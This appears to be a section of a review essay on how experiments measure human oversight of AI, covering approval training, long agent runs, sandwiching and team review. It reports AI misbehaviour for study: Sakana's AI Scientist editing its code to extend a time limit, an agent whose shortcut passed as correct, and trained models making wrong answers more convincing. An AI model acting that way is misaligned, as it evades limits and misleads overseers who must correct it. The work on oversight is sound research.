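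The same could be true of critics, debates and other help for overseers. To find out, researchers could show people a model's answers to the same questions before and after approval training, and give half the people the help. The help would be worth having if it caught errors that approval training had made harder to see. The participants should not be the people whose ratings trained the model, or the experiment might measure only how well the model had learned their particular weaknesses. An advisor assigned to argue for a wrong answer is a cheaper substitute, but it may lie less skillfully than a trained model, as GPT-4 did in 2023, or try harder to persuade.

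### From single answers to days of work

Ten minutes is a short time to check a program, and many AI systems now do much longer jobs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

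The 27-hour figure is approximate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error applies here, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours of skilled work is far more than any participant in these experiments had to check at once.

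For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed biologists and computer scientists who were testing how well AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, did ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It failed to average each fly's speed before averaging across the flies, but its results were close enough to the right ones to pass, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded.

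The team reviewed the agent's steps and found that it had used one fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer. Most of the experiments in the earlier sections would have scored this output as correct and an overseer's rejection of it as under-reliance.

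Another error arose because Python starts numbering the items in a list at 0 and MATLAB starts at 1. An agent that moves data between the two programming languages without adjusting for this attaches every label to the wrong video frame, but the program still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

In principle, the overseer could read everything the agent did. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading the log would take about half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

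Suppose instead that one of an agent's 100 steps is faulty, and an overseer has time to check ten steps and notices the fault 60% of the time when checking the faulty one. Choosing the ten at random would catch the fault 6% of the time. The overseer can do much better by knowing where faults show. The lead researcher in the biology laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. He could see at a glance if they didn't, which meant something had gone wrong earlier. However, the plot would not reveal labels shifted by one frame.

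Experiments with single answers therefore probably overstate how many errors people would catch in long work. But they leave out things a real overseer can do. Passi and Singh call one of these steering, which means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. They give the example of Sakana AI's automated researcher, the AI Scientist, which tried to edit its code to extend a time limit when its experiments ran too long. An overseer who had put the limit where the agent couldn't change it would not have needed to notice the attempt. An experiment in which people only accept or reject finished work can't measure this kind of success.

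The fieldwork provides examples rather than catch rates. The laboratory was benchmarking the agents, not supervising them in its own research, and the team examined outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching every run. To measure catch rates, researchers could plant faults at chosen steps in real agent runs and ask professionals to check them with their usual tools. They could also vary run length and include some runs that reached the right result by a bad method.

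This would be expensive. If 30 professionals each checked ten runs, half of them faulty, at half a day per run, the experiment would take 150 working days. With a catch rate of 30% and the same correlation between one person's results as in the earlier example (0.1), the 95% confidence interval would still be about plus or minus nine percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether the catch rate falls sharply as runs get longer, but not to compare two similar forms of help.

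Automatic checks can also miss shortcomings in agents' work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when evaluators score their work as a whole instead of with an algorithm. Holistic scoring requires experts who can recognise good work, and such experts may not always exist.

### Questions no expert can answer

An experiment can score an overseer only if someone knows the right answer. Researchers therefore can't directly test oversight of AI systems more capable than any expert. The usual reply is that sandwiching was designed for this problem. A non-expert overseeing a current model is in the same position as an expert overseeing a future one would be, so methods that work for the non-expert may also work for the expert.

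One way to test this reply is to see what happens as the AI's performance approaches the person's. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the combination of person and AI usually outperformed both of them working alone only when the person was better than the AI. In those cases, people seem to have chosen between their own answers and the AI's with some skill, because settling somewhere between the two would have made them perform worse than they did alone.

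Teams lost that advantage when the AI was stronger, which is a reason not to assume that a method that works with a slightly stronger AI will keep working with a much stronger one. The evidence is indirect, because the cases where people were stronger came from different tasks, which may have suited teamwork for other reasons. Recchia and colleagues also note that, in the meta-analysis, working together led to losses on average when the task was to make a decision, as an overseer must, and to gains when it was to create something. They add that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no significant overall gain or loss.

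Agarwal and colleagues similarly predict that fact-checkers who had matched GPT-4o would do worse than the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, even with its help. Sandwiching has given mixed results. The gains Bowman and colleagues found on exam questions may disappear as the AI improves, because participants could have relied on what they already knew. On QuALITY, participants could check the model's quotations against the story, and they could still have done so with a stronger model.

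Recchia and colleagues recommend treating oversight as a game between an evaluator and a stronger, possibly deceptive model, and asking which advantages let the evaluator win. An evaluator who wins by knowing more will lose to a better model, but one who wins because software verifies every quotation may keep winning, as long as the quotations contain enough evidence to settle the question.

Sandwiching experiments resemble real oversight least in the evidence available to the overseer. Experts can write an answer key only for questions they can settle, so the evidence usually exists somewhere, in a textbook, a law report or the story itself, even if a non-expert may fail to find or understand it. For questions beyond expert knowledge, the evidence may not exist yet. The experiments are therefore likely to overestimate how well overseers can judge claims that nobody can check. They may be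 a fair guide where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with the product of two large matrices, because a person can then test an answer they could not have worked out.

An AI's reputation could also make oversight harder. The overseer may already know or guess what the AI would say, even if the method of oversight hides its answer, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this could bias the overseer's judgement before any checking begins. In their example, a person must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human aims. The person may be inclined to believe the model because it has long been right on other subjects, and because the institution has an interest in a favourable verdict.

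For some current work, the experiments may be too pessimistic, because people are still the stronger party. METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models the research group Epoch AI tried on its own work tasks met its standard for employees. Staff who can recognise inadequate work are much better placed to oversee AI than a freelancer judging a sentence in Lojban. This advantage may not last, because METR now rates newer models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

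Researchers could extrapolate more reliably by showing the same AI answers to beginners, graduates and specialists, then repeating the experiment with a stronger AI. For each combination, they would compare the overseers' score with the deference baseline. If a method's advantage over that baseline shrinks steadily as the gap between overseers and AI widens, the method will probably fail beyond expert level. A constant advantage would be encouraging, but a system that knows more than all experts could still make kinds of errors that none of the tests included.

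Researchers could also use questions that nobody can answer yet but that events will settle, such as the outcome of an experiment still under way. Overseers would judge the AI's prediction and its reasons now, and researchers would score those judgements once the result was known. No expert could supply the answer in advance, a condition that sandwiching only imitates. The method is slow, and a well-reasoned prediction can fail by chance, so it would take many questions to separate good judgement from luck. It also can't cover questions that events never settle.

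### Strangers, small stakes and no colleagues

Most participants in these experiments are hired for a session and lose little by being wrong. People might try harder if the decision mattered. Payment and feedback doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, though anyone could check those puzzles with simple arithmetic.

Effort helps less when people can't interpret the evidence. The freelancers Recchia and colleagues hired did no better than the AI, even in the wave with a $15 bonus for each right answer. One of them, unable to settle a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Wen and colleagues paid evaluators twice as much for a right verdict on a story as for a wrong one, but the evaluators still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. Low stakes probably make experiments underestimate how many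 errors people catch on tasks they can check, and make less difference on tasks they can't.

Other features of the laboratory probably make catch rates too high. Participants who sign up for a study of AI advice may suspect a trick and look for it. They also have nothing else to do, whereas Passi and Singh warn that organisations often add review to an already full workload. A single session gives participants little time to become complacent, as Passi and Singh expect people to do with agents that are usually right. Passi and Singh did not measure this effect, but it fits the evidence on rare errors.

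Researchers can ask participants afterwards whether they expected planted errors, but people who have just learned about the errors may claim to have suspected them. A better test would follow staff for months in their normal work, after they had agreed in general to occasional planted errors, as airports do with X-ray screeners. Comparing the first week with the tenth would show whether people stop looking for errors. The planted errors would have to be harmless if missed, or someone would have to remove them before the work moved on.

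A participant's decision is usually final and carries no risk for them, while a real overseer may need a manager's agreement to stop a project. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. An experiment would count an overseer as successful for noticing an error, even if that person couldn't act on it at work. Researchers could record separately whether people noticed a problem, reported it and got it corrected.

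Most experiments give participants nobody to consult, so the results understate how many errors real oversight can catch. The fly error, for example, came to light when a team reviewed the agent's steps. If one reviewer catches 40% of errors, two whose misses were unrelated would together catch 64%. In practice, both will tend to miss the same difficult errors. If each catches 70% of the easier half of errors and 10% of the harder half, together they catch 55% overall but only 19% of the harder ones. Adding a reviewer can also increase wrongful rejections. If either can reject an answer and each wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, together they could reject nearly 10%.

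Adding a second reviewer could make the first less careful, or the second might simply agree with the first. To measure the net effect, researchers could randomly assign whole teams to have one reviewer, two who work separately, or two who see each other's decisions. If they assigned individuals instead, people who work together would soon learn who had a second reviewer and adjust how carefully they checked.

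### The case for artificial experiments

A realistic trial can make causes harder to identify. When a company replaces one AI system with another, the system's accuracy and style, the staff's expectations and the work itself may all change at once. If staff then miss more errors, nobody can tell which change was responsible. In the experiment with Greek teachers, only the supposed source of the grade changed. Wen and colleagues likewise kept the questions and time limits the same and varied only whether the model had received the training. These controls identified the causes more clearly than a survey of errors in a real workplace could have.

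People can also act on a failure without knowing how often it happens. Morey and colleagues found that a prominent AI prediction drew nursing students away from patient data that contradicted it. A hospital can test a different display without first knowing how often this happens among its own staff. Similarly, one well-controlled demonstration that training on approval can make errors harder to see is enough to justify a developer looking for the effect in its own models.

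How well a result applies to real oversight depends on whether the experiment made the job easier or harder. Dissanayake and colleagues tested programmers who were building small functions and knew that the automatic checks were limited, yet the programmers missed most of the defects. People reviewing much longer programs without such a warning would probably do no better on equally subtle defects. By contrast, when people with no relevant knowledge fail to correct an AI on film trivia, this is weak evidence about specialists checking work in their own field.

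Many experiments make the overseer's job easier than real oversight in some ways and harder in others. The evaluators in the story experiment had a single task and a financial reason to get it right, which made the job easier, but the three-minute limit made it much harder. Repeating the experiment with half an hour per story could show which matters more. If approval training still made wrong answers more convincing, the time limit would not be the explanation. If the effect disappeared, giving overseers more time would be a practical remedy for texts that they have time to read in full.
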